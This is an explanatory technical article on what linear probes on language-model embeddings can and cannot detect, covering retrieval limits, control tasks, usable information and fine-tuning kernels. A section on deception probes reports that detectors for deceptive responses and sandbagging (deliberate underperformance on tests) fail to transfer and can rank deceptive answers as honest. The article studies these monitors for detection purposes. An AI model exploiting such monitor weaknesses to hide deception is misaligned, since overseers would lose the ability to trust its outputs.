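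c − (t − t₁)²(t − t₂)²

This expression multiplies out to a constant plus a weighted sum of the four coordinates. It equals c for the two relevant documents and is negative for all the others if c is small enough. Four coordinates and a constant are therefore enough to retrieve any pair from a collection of any size.

The drawback of a construction of this size is the precision it needs. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) analyse one in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, and for pairs from 46 documents they can guarantee a margin of only about one hundred-millionth. They also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to get close to the best margin possible in any dimension. This number grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, which helps explain how a system with 768 dimensions can search 20 million passages.

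Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT dataset to test how well real models retrieve many different combinations of documents. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "who likes X?", and exactly two people like X. All the relevant people come from a pool of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only those 46 people's documents. The table shows recall, the percentage of relevant documents that appear in a system's top results.

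| System | d | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | one coordinate per word | 93.6 | 97.8 |

BM25 is a decades-old formula that counts shared words. Its score is also a weighted sum over coordinates, so linearity alone doesn't explain why the language models fail here. But BM25's recall fell by almost 90% when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents together with the queries, answered every query correctly.

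Scores rose when the researchers kept more of each vector, but a lack of dimensions does not fully explain the low scores. When the researchers optimised query and document vectors directly, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version of the dataset, so a model with 4,096 dimensions that fails on it must have some other problem. On the full dataset, further training on similar queries about other items brought recall in the top 10 to at most 2.8%. Training on the test queries themselves brought it above 98%, even with 32 dimensions.

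In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) narrowed the problem to how models compute the query vector. They froze the document embeddings and used the correct answers to fit the best vector they could find for each query. This gave a recall of at least 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, even with a small 768-dimensional model. When trained models computed the vectors from the query's wording, recall rarely exceeded 50%. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned its training queries perfectly but reached a recall of only 6.8% on new ones.

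In the terms used for probes, the approximation error was close to zero, meaning that good weights existed for almost every query. The models failed to find those weights from the query's words. A search engine can't use fitted query vectors, since fitting them requires already knowing the answers, but they show that the dimension limit was not binding on these datasets.

Embedding dimension does limit single vectors in some retrieval tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of queries and documents for which single vectors need exponentially many dimensions to rank every relevant document above the irrelevant ones, while a modest number of vectors per document is enough. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning substantially improved models that use several vectors but barely improved single-vector models.

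### How many features fit

Every parity is +1 on about half of all strings, whereas most properties people care about are rare. A text is seldom about dogs, tax law and chess all at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out how much this rarity helps. They suppose that there are m features, at most k of which are active in any text, and that the embedding is a sum of one fixed vector per active feature. They ask how large d must be for a linear probe to recover every feature in every such text.

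When the number of features m is much larger than the embedding dimension d, the feature vectors can't all be perpendicular, so a probe for "dogs" also responds slightly to "chess". If each unwanted response is at most μ, then k active features can produce a total of up to kμ, and a probe that has to tell 0 from 1 needs this total to stay below one half. Random directions keep each unwanted response within μ once d exceeds about 4 ln(m)/μ². With a million features and four active at a time, μ must be just under 1/8, which requires about 3,500 dimensions, fewer than Llama 3.1 8B has.

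A billion features would take only about 5,300 dimensions, because d grows with the logarithm of m. Doubling the number of active features to eight increases d much more, to about 14,000, because it halves μ, which quadruples d.

Garg and colleagues prove that better-chosen directions can't improve much on this. Linear recovery needs d to grow at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and d on the order of k² log m is enough. With a nonlinear decoder, d on the order of k log(m/k) is enough. An embedding that is a plain sum of feature vectors can therefore contain features that a nonlinear method recovers but a linear probe does not. The lower bound for linear recovery also holds for yes-or-no features with a separate threshold for each probe, so adding a constant to the score, or passing it through an increasing function such as the logistic, doesn't avoid the bound.

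These results are for the worst case, where a probe must succeed on every combination of up to k features. In most texts, some of the unwanted responses are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. A probe that is allowed to fail on a few texts can therefore work with fewer dimensions. Real embeddings also need not be sums of this kind.

### Shells and circles

Even a single feature in a handful of dimensions can have the wrong shape for a linear probe. Suppose the embeddings of ordinary cases cluster around a centre c, and those of unusual cases lie in a shell around the cluster. The squared distance from the centre,

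‖h − c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2c·h + ‖c‖²

separates the two groups, but it contains the squares of the coordinates. If the shell and the cluster are both symmetric around c, every weighted sum has the same average in both groups and an AUC of 0.5.

As an exception, a linear probe can pick out the texts nearest to a chosen point c, other than the origin, when all embeddings have the same length, as some forms of normalisation ensure. ‖h‖² is then constant, so the distance from c depends only on c·h. Geometrically, the embeddings lie on a sphere, and the probe's plane cuts a round cap off it.

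Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, may have found a shell in practice, though in a film recommender rather than a language model. They planted fake user profiles, each a copy of a real user's viewing list with one to three films added, and tried to detect them from frozen 64-dimensional embeddings. Scoring profiles by their distance from the average embedding gave an AUC of 0.58. A linear probe trained on the true labels got 0.47, no better than chance.

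The evidence is thin. Swarup and colleagues examined 20 tests, and the distance score's result (p = 0.01) was not significant after correction for that number. The result for a closely related score, the distance to the nearer of two cluster centres, was still significant. In an easier version of the attack, the distance score got 0.56 and their own linear detector got 0.53. On two other datasets, the linear detector did far better than the distance score, by 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.81 to 0.50. They say only that the 0.58 is consistent with a limit of linear functions.

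The evidence for circles in language models is stronger. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle in their middle layers. If the seven days are evenly spaced, day j has the coordinates cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7). A linear probe on these coordinates can use a straight line to separate any single day, or any run of neighbouring days such as the weekend, from the rest.

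But no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. The segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday, and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. Exclusive-or fails for the same reason, because the diagonals of a square cross. A linear probe for the number of the day, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, can explain at most 66% of the variance, because the number jumps from 7 to 1 between neighbouring points on the circle. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, every linear function scores exactly at chance when separating odd months from even ones.

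Two linear probes, one for each coordinate, can still recover the day's position on the circle, and a short nonlinear calculation turns that position into any function of the day. Combining two positions is harder. Finding the day that falls a given number of days after another requires adding two angles, and the cosine of the sum depends on products of their cosines and sines. Exclusive or is the simplest case, in which every angle is either zero or half a turn.

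Lee and colleagues list other shapes that researchers have reported, including a spiral for the numbers in two-digit sums and, in a recurrent network, concentric shells for a token's position. For basic grammar, restricting probes to linear functions seems to reduce accuracy only a little. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) trained small nonlinear probes to assign words to 45 parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo and BERT, two early language models. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of their best result when they projected the vectors onto ten or fewer dimensions. Linear probes did only slightly worse, which Hernandez and Andreas take as a sign that the encoding is compact but not quite linear.

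### Present but not linearly readable

A linear probe can also fail because the embedding has lost the information. The film recommender uses only which films people rated, not the ratings they gave. Swarup and colleagues prove that if two groups of profiles differ only in something the embedding ignores, any detector that works from the embedding, however complicated, has an AUC of exactly 0.5. The embedding had lost most of the trace of the copied profiles. Comparing the viewing lists directly, without any embedding, detected the same fakes with an AUC of 0.97.

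In 2025 Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard transformers that read from left to right are injective, which means that two different texts never have the same embedding at the last token. This holds with probability one when the initial weights are random, and it remains true after any finite number of training steps. Every property of a text, including its spelling, its number of words and the parity of any set of its characters, is therefore some function of its embedding.

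An injective embedding gives each text a different vector, so any property of the text is a function of its embedding. That function can take almost any form, and a linear probe may be unable to compute it. For example, a single number is enough to distinguish any ten texts, but a linear probe on that number can only set a threshold, with either side counted as positive. It can produce just 20 of the 1,024 ways to divide the ten texts into positives and negatives.

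The two theorems can apply to the same model. If a language model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings reads every string of 30 zeros and ones, injectivity means that each string gets its own embedding, so every parity is a function of the embedding. Forster's bound implies that there is at least one parity that no linear probe can compute. A nonlinear decoder for that parity must exist, but injectivity sets no minimum distance between the embeddings of different texts, so the decoder may need more numerical precision or more labelled examples than anyone has.

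## What does a probe's accuracy show?

A linear probe can classify its whole training sample correctly even if the labels came from tossing a coin. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that any d of the vectors are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to label the points positive or negative. A linear function without a constant can separate the positives from the negatives in

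2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A constant counts as one more dimension. The four kinds of film review in the sarcasm example have two coordinates and a constant, so the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The missing two are exclusive-or and its reverse.

Dividing by 2^N gives the chance that random labels are separable, which equals the chance of fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Separation is certain with d points or fewer, and its chance is exactly one half with 2d points. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of d = 4,096, so the chance is one half at 8,192 texts (8,194 if the probe has a constant). It falls from about 98% at 8,000 texts to about 1% at 8,400. If the embeddings lie in a flat subspace, its dimension takes the place of d.

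A perfect fit to 5,000 texts is therefore no evidence that the embeddings encode the labelled property, so researchers score probes on held-out texts. If the labels are coin tosses, the expected accuracy on held-out texts is 50%, however well the probe fits its training sample. Regularisation, such as the ridge penalty, helps by limiting how closely the probe can fit noise.

Even a held-out score partly reflects the training procedure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a median AUC of 0.814 for a linear probe trained with settings tuned for much larger probes. A standard logistic regression reached 0.944. Held-out texts also reuse words from the training texts, so the score doesn't fully test how a probe handles new words.

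### Control tasks

A probe trained to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech may learn that vectors for "table" usually go with "noun". It will then usually label "table" correctly in new sentences, whether or not the network represents nouns as such. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this kind of memorisation can go. They randomly chose one of 45 tags for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, in both training and test sentences. "Table" might always count as a verb, for example. The network can't have learned these arbitrary categories, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

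They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task the probe's selectivity. The table gives their results in per cent for the first layer of the language model ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
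| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real grammar, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. But even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right on held-out sentences. Shrinking the probes barely reduced their accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably raise it.

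Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, only 0.3 points below the second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely on recognising the word, which is harder to do from the second layer.

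A control task has to preserve the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer when patched into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

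High selectivity still does not show which feature a probe uses, because randomizing the labels breaks their link to accidental cues as well as to the target property. If all the dishonest answers in a dataset happen to be long, a probe that detects length will be accurate on the real labels, fail on random ones and look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property.

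### What random features can do

Control tasks vary the labels. A second kind of check varies the network. Kutluozen and colleagues, whose simulation included an accurate probe on an untrained network, also give a formal version of that result. Let each of the d coordinates be a randomly drawn function of the input, never larger than K in absolute value (before a common rescaling). Let there be k targets, each of which is a weighted average over all the functions that could have been drawn. R measures how large these weights have to be. For a total squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

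d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

The proof uses sampling. A probe on d random functions replaces the average over all possible functions with an average over those d, and the squared error shrinks like 1/d. 8,000 random coordinates are enough for one target when K = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The result does not conflict with Forster's bound, because R can be very large for a function that varies as sharply as the parity of 30 bits.

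High accuracy is therefore compatible with two very different embeddings. In the first, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the embedding is mostly a flat copy of the variables of interest. If z(x) holds these variables, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1, then

h(x) = A z(x) + μ + e(x)

where A is a matrix, μ is a constant vector, and the remainder e(x) is uncorrelated with z(x) and has at most σ² times the variance of A z(x). The smaller σ² is, the better the description fits. In the second kind of embedding, a probe can also recover z, but z accounts for only a small part of the variance.

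They propose three diagnostics to tell these cases apart:

- Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards and measures how much of the embedding's variance z explains. Suppose 2 coordinates hold z and 98 others, with the same variance, hold unrelated things. A probe recovers z perfectly, so the forward R², the share of the variance of z that it explains, is 1. The reverse R² is only 0.02. It can never exceed the share of variance in the embedding's r leading principal components, the r perpendicular directions along which it varies most, where r is the number of independent variables in z.
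- Spectral concentration keeps those r components, rescales each to variance 1, and measures how much of them z explains on average.
- Out-of-distribution generalisation fits a probe under one condition and tests it under another.

A linear world model with a small remainder must do well on all three, so a low score on any of them rules out such a model, though high scores on all three don't establish that there is one.

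In their simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues passed the two hidden variables through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small nonlinear network with 1,024 outputs. They trained the network and a linear readout together to recover the two variables, once with a penalty on large weights and once without. The forward R² was 1.000 in both cases, but the reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it, compared with about 0.2 for the untrained network. Their explanation is that reading a variable from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty pushes the variables into the directions with the most variance.

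The pretrained networks tested were all vision models, not language models. The main test used drawings of four people and two animals in two styles, underwater and Western, and z was the twelve coordinates of their positions. The table gives the results for six vision transformers, and the number after each slash is for the same architecture before any training. The last column is the correlation between true and predicted positions when the probe was fitted on drawings in the other style.

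| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of maximum reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer between styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
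| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training clearly added structure, but none of these models comes close to a linear world model of the positions. From the smallest DINOv3 to the largest, the forward R² rose while the reverse R² fell, so the positions became easier to predict from the embeddings but accounted for a smaller share of the embeddings' variance. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, two pretrained models reached 28–36% of the maximum reverse R², compared with 7–11% before training.

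The diagnostics don't measure a model's quality. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, training lowered DINOv3-B/16's reverse R² from 0.61 to 0.09 but improved its forward R². Position and size account for much of the variation in these images, so an untrained network whose output stays close to the pixels gets a high reverse R². In two of six comparisons on simple images, whether training raised or lowered the reverse R² depended on how the researchers coded the variables.

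A variable's small share of the variance matters little for prediction, as long as the penalty on the probe's weights is not too strong. With a fixed ridge penalty, Kutluozen and colleagues found a forward R² of only 0.33 for the untrained DINOv3-B/16 and 0.88 for the pretrained model. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised these to 0.66 and 0.91, so more than half of the apparent benefit of training had come from the fixed penalty.

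### Should a probe be simple?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, on the grounds that a weak probe can't learn the task by itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this reasoning. In their view, a probe measures the mutual information between an embedding and a label,

I(y; h) = H(y) − H(y | h)

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(y | h) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that sees the embedding. A real probe's average loss, −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true label, cannot be lower than H(y | h). Subtracting the loss from H(y) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best available probe gives the tightest bound. For English parts of speech, H(y) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors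 carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag.

They also object to selectivity as a criterion. A plain lookup table that remembers each word's tag is the ideal solution to a control task, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, though memorising words is part of knowing a language. Their own baseline replaces BERT's vectors with vectors that depend only on the word. (According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as both are randomised.)

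But Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their definition. If a model is injective, its embeddings contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the network. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't define ease of extraction.

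Their experiments show why a definition is needed. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT's estimated information about parts of speech was higher than fastText's in only five languages. In Turkish, it was 0.13 bits lower. The true information can't be lower under their assumptions, because BERT's vectors determine the word. Even the best of 50 neural probes falls short of an ideal predictor, so the estimate depends on the probes and the data.

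Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this dependence part of the definition. Choose a class V of predictors. The usable information is

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

where H_V(y | h) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve from the embedding, and H_V(y) is the lowest loss without the embedding. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear functions and the loss is squared error, it is R² times the variance of y, so the R² of the best linear probe is already a measure of usable information.

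In the sarcasm example, the embedding carries 1 bit of ordinary information about the verdict, but a logistic probe can use none of it. If a later layer adds the product of the two coordinates, the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1. The ordinary information stays at 1 bit, because no computation on the embedding can increase it. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but lets a reader understand the message.

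They also prove that usable information can be estimated from a sample of n texts. For linear functions, with embeddings, labels and weights all limited to length 1, the estimation error is at most about 35/√n with 95% confidence. This bound is loose, since it takes about 120,000 texts to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. But it does not depend on d, which helps explain why a probe with more weights than training texts can still work if a penalty keeps the weights small.

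Whether a probe should be simple depends on the claim being tested. A linear probe is suited to claims about what a linear readout, such as an output matrix or a linear audit, can use, but it can't establish that information is missing. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on, their nonlinear probe reached 92.3% accuracy, while the simpler one, which was linear in each word's vector, reached 89.0%. Researchers also need a baseline for any kind of probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a version of the usable-information measure that counts only what an embedding adds to a known variable, which could be the identity of the word or the length of the text.

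### From one dataset to another

Accuracy and usable information are both averages over a particular distribution of texts, so neither determines how well the same probe will do on other texts. For example, Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUCs from 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive responses by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The paper cautions that these were simple settings, in which the deception is generally obvious to anyone who reads the whole transcript.

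In 2026 another researcher ran the same responses through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained a probe on each of three datasets: roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. On held-out responses from the same dataset, each model's mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91. On the other two datasets, the mean over 30 tests was 0.468. When probes trained on roleplaying had to judge sandbagging, the AUC was below 0.5 for every model:

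| Model | AUC on sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 |

These probes usually ranked deceptive responses as more honest than honest ones. Reversing their scores would give AUCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but discovering that they need reversing requires labelled examples of sandbagging.

A probe that separates deceptive from honest responses perfectly in training can rank them in reverse on another dataset. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for deceptive responses and −1 for honest ones in every dataset, and another reflects style. In the training data, the style coordinate is +3 for deceptive responses and −3 for honest ones. Both coordinates predict the label perfectly, but ridge regression gives larger weights to larger coordinates, so with a tiny penalty the weights are 0.1 and 0.3. Deceptive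 responses score 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and honest ones −1. If the style is reversed in a second dataset, deceptive responses score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and honest ones 0.8. The AUC falls from 1 to 0, even though weights of 1 and 0 would have been perfect on both datasets. In the real data, the roleplaying responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice answers, so style may well contribute, but the cause is not known.

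*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides the evidence that usable weights exist. Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on roleplaying responses with Llama 3.1 8B. It reached AUCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on sandbagging itself reached 0.869, using only the 100 leading principal components of the roleplaying data. A linear function could therefore use the information, but training on roleplaying produced the wrong function. Yoo and Skapars read a different layer from the earlier test and prepared the vectors differently, which was enough to raise the same model's sandbagging result from 0.157 to 0.606.

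Yoo and Skapars then looked for components that would carry over to other datasets. Using labels from the target dataset, they found about 14 that let a probe trained only on roleplaying reach an AUC of 0.832 on sandbagging. Without such labels, they had a language model describe each component and judge how general it was. This raised the AUC to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

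More varied training data may be a better remedy. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the responses changed. Probes trained on several styles had an average AUC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. Training on several styles worked at both 4 and 27 billion parameters, so Kumar attributes the earlier failure to narrow training data rather than the probes' form.

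A transfer test is more demanding when its datasets differ more. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.000 in all six tests in which a probe trained on lies about one subject was tested on lies about another. But the prompts for every subject followed the same template, and the probe may have learned that template, as the paper acknowledges. Length can matter as much as subject or style. Kramár and colleagues found that probes for detecting misuse generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones.

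A probe validated on one dataset has a known accuracy only for texts like those in that dataset. Before relying on it elsewhere, users need labelled texts from the new setting, at least to check that its scores aren't reversed there. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) recommends that organisations give up on a universal detector and build a separate probe for each kind of deception that worries them.

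## How does a linear probe differ from fine-tuning the whole network?

Anyone with labelled texts from a new setting can use them to fit another probe or to retrain the network itself. To compare the two, write the predictor as

f(x) = w·h(x; θ) + b

where θ stands for all the weights that the network uses to compute the embedding. Fitting a probe changes only w and b, while fine-tuning changes θ as well. A fine-tuned predictor is still a weighted sum of d numbers, but training has adapted the numbers themselves to the labels.

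### One step of training

Suppose the training text is x′, its label is y′ and the loss is ½(y′ − f(x′))². Write r for the residual y′ − f(x′), and J(x) for the matrix of derivatives of h(x; θ), which has a row for each of the d coordinates and a column for each weight in θ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes the changes

Δw = ηr h(x′), Δb = ηr, Δθ = ηr J(x′)ᵀw

To first order, the prediction for another text x changes by h(x)·Δw + Δb + w·J(x)Δθ. This equals ηr K(x, x′), where

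K(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′) + 1 + wᵀJ(x)J(x′)ᵀw

Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a correction to the prediction for x′ moves the prediction for x. Since each weight in θ belongs to one layer, the last term is a sum over layers:

K(x, x′) = [h(x)·h(x′) + 1] + K_L(x, x′) + … + K₁(x, x′) + K₀(x, x′)

Here K_ℓ is the dot product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights of layer ℓ, and K₀ is the same product for the table of token vectors. A probe keeps only the part in brackets. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it drops the other 33 terms.

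If two texts have perpendicular embeddings, correcting a probe on one changes its output on the other only through the constant term. Fine-tuning the whole network on one text can still change the output on the other, through any layer where the two texts' gradients overlap.

### Starting from zero

All the terms outside the brackets contain w twice. If w = 0 at the start, J(x′)ᵀw is zero and θ does not change, so the first step of full fine-tuning is the same as a probe's. After that step w is no longer zero, and θ starts to change too.

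The network's part of the kernel then grows roughly with the square of the length of w. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, measured this in RoBERTa, an early language model, on a small dataset about whether a text implies a statement. With the usual small random w, of length 0.95, the network's part had a norm of 13.9, against 51.0 for the probe's part, and accounted for about 20% of the first change in the model's outputs. When they fitted a probe first and started fine-tuning from its weights, w was 26 times as long, at 24.8, and the network's part was about 520 times as large, at 7,250. It then accounted for practically all of the first change.

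These formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most people train language models with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) show that early in training Adam's steps depend on little more than the signs of the gradients, and they derive a different kernel for Adam. A very small w therefore no longer keeps θ nearly fixed. Shrinking w a thousandfold leaves the signs of the gradients unchanged, so θ moves as far as before. θ stays fixed on the first step only if w is exactly zero.

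### What the first-order expansion omits

The expansion describes a whole training run only if the output changes almost linearly with the weights at each step and the gradients stay close to their initial values. Malladi and colleagues call these conditions linearisation and fixed features. When both hold, fine-tuning amounts to fitting a linear function of the gradient vector, so it is a kind of linear probe with one coordinate for each of the network's weights rather than d coordinates.

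In experiments on 14 tasks, they found that fine-tuning often behaved like this when they turned the task into filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was ___" to a film review and comparing "great" with "terrible" as the missing word. Their theory applies only if the pretrained network is nearly right at the start, so it doesn't cover a network whose newly added w has random values.

In general the gradients do change, and this is how fine-tuning can create a feature that the frozen embedding lacks. Take the film reviews again, with wording a and sincerity b both equal to ±1 and the exclusive-or label ab. Suppose the network has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and the embedding is

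h = (a, b, |a + θb| − 1)

At θ = 0 the third coordinate is zero for every review, so no probe predicts better than a constant. For θ between −1 and 1 the third coordinate equals θab, so fine-tuning fits the function w₁a + w₂b + w₃θab plus a constant. This function matches the label when w₃θ = 1 and the other terms are zero.

If w₃ also starts at zero, both w₃ and θ stay at zero, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If w₃ starts at 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the coefficient w₃θ is 0.13 after five steps and 0.999 after ten. Both w₃ and θ end up close to 1.

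The first-order expansion around the starting point holds w₃ at 0.1 in the term that contains θ. It includes the feature ab but would need θ = 10 to fit the labels, where the real third coordinate is 9 + ab rather than 10ab. The expansion omits the product of the changes in w₃ and θ, which accounts for almost all of the real network's ability to fit the labels.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, observed a similar change in real embeddings. They grouped labelled examples into clusters that each contain a single label and whose convex hulls don't overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, linear functions can separate the labels. In the smallest BERT model, with 128 dimensions, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters from 653 to 46 for grammatical relations between words and from 402 to 40 for the functions of prepositions, leaving one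 cluster per label in both cases.

Yet fine-tuning improved a small nonlinear probe only from 86.7% to 89.0% on the grammatical relations and from 74.1% to 74.4% on the prepositions. Most of the usable information was already in the embeddings, and fine-tuning mainly rearranged it into a linear form. On a third task, sorting questions into 50 types, the nonlinear probe improved from 68.1% to 84.0%, so fine-tuning did more than rearrange existing information. In one case, fine-tuning lowered a larger BERT model's accuracy on preposition functions from 86.3% to 85.1%. In the 768-dimensional version of BERT, the labels of every task except question types were linearly separable before fine-tuning.

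### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between a probe and full fine-tuning. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds a product BA to it, where A has only r rows and B only r columns. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If BA stays at zero, training changes only the probe. A larger r allows more of the changes that full fine-tuning could make.

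Usually A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the network initially behaves as before. In the first step only B changes. Where full fine-tuning would add G to W₀, LoRA adds GAᵀA. When the entries of A have variance σ², AᵀA is on average rσ² times the identity, so LoRA's first step is on average rσ² times the full fine-tuning step. The probe's part of the kernel is the same in both methods.

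Tomihari and Sato prove a version of this for a network in which h is a linear function of the input. For any ε between 0 and 1, the network's part of the kernel is within a margin proportional to ε of rσ² times its value in full fine-tuning, with probability at least

1 − 4 exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4)

For r of 37 or less, this expression is negative for every ε, so the theorem gives no guarantee at many of the ranks people use. In the paper's measurements on RoBERTa, the network's part of LoRA's kernel had a norm of 0.02, compared with 13.9 for full fine-tuning, but its singular values fell off in a similar pattern. LoRA therefore starts out even closer to a probe than full fine-tuning does. It can still create new features later, and in the film-review example changing a single weight was enough to do this.

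### Convexity, cost and data

The table compares the three methods for Llama 3.1 8B, assuming that LoRA adapts two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each layer and that every trained number takes two bytes.

| | Linear probe | LoRA, r = 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers trained | 4,097 | about 17 million | 8 billion |
| Storage per task | 8 kilobytes | 34 megabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Training problem | convex | not convex | not convex |
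| Can add a feature that h lacks | no | yes | yes |

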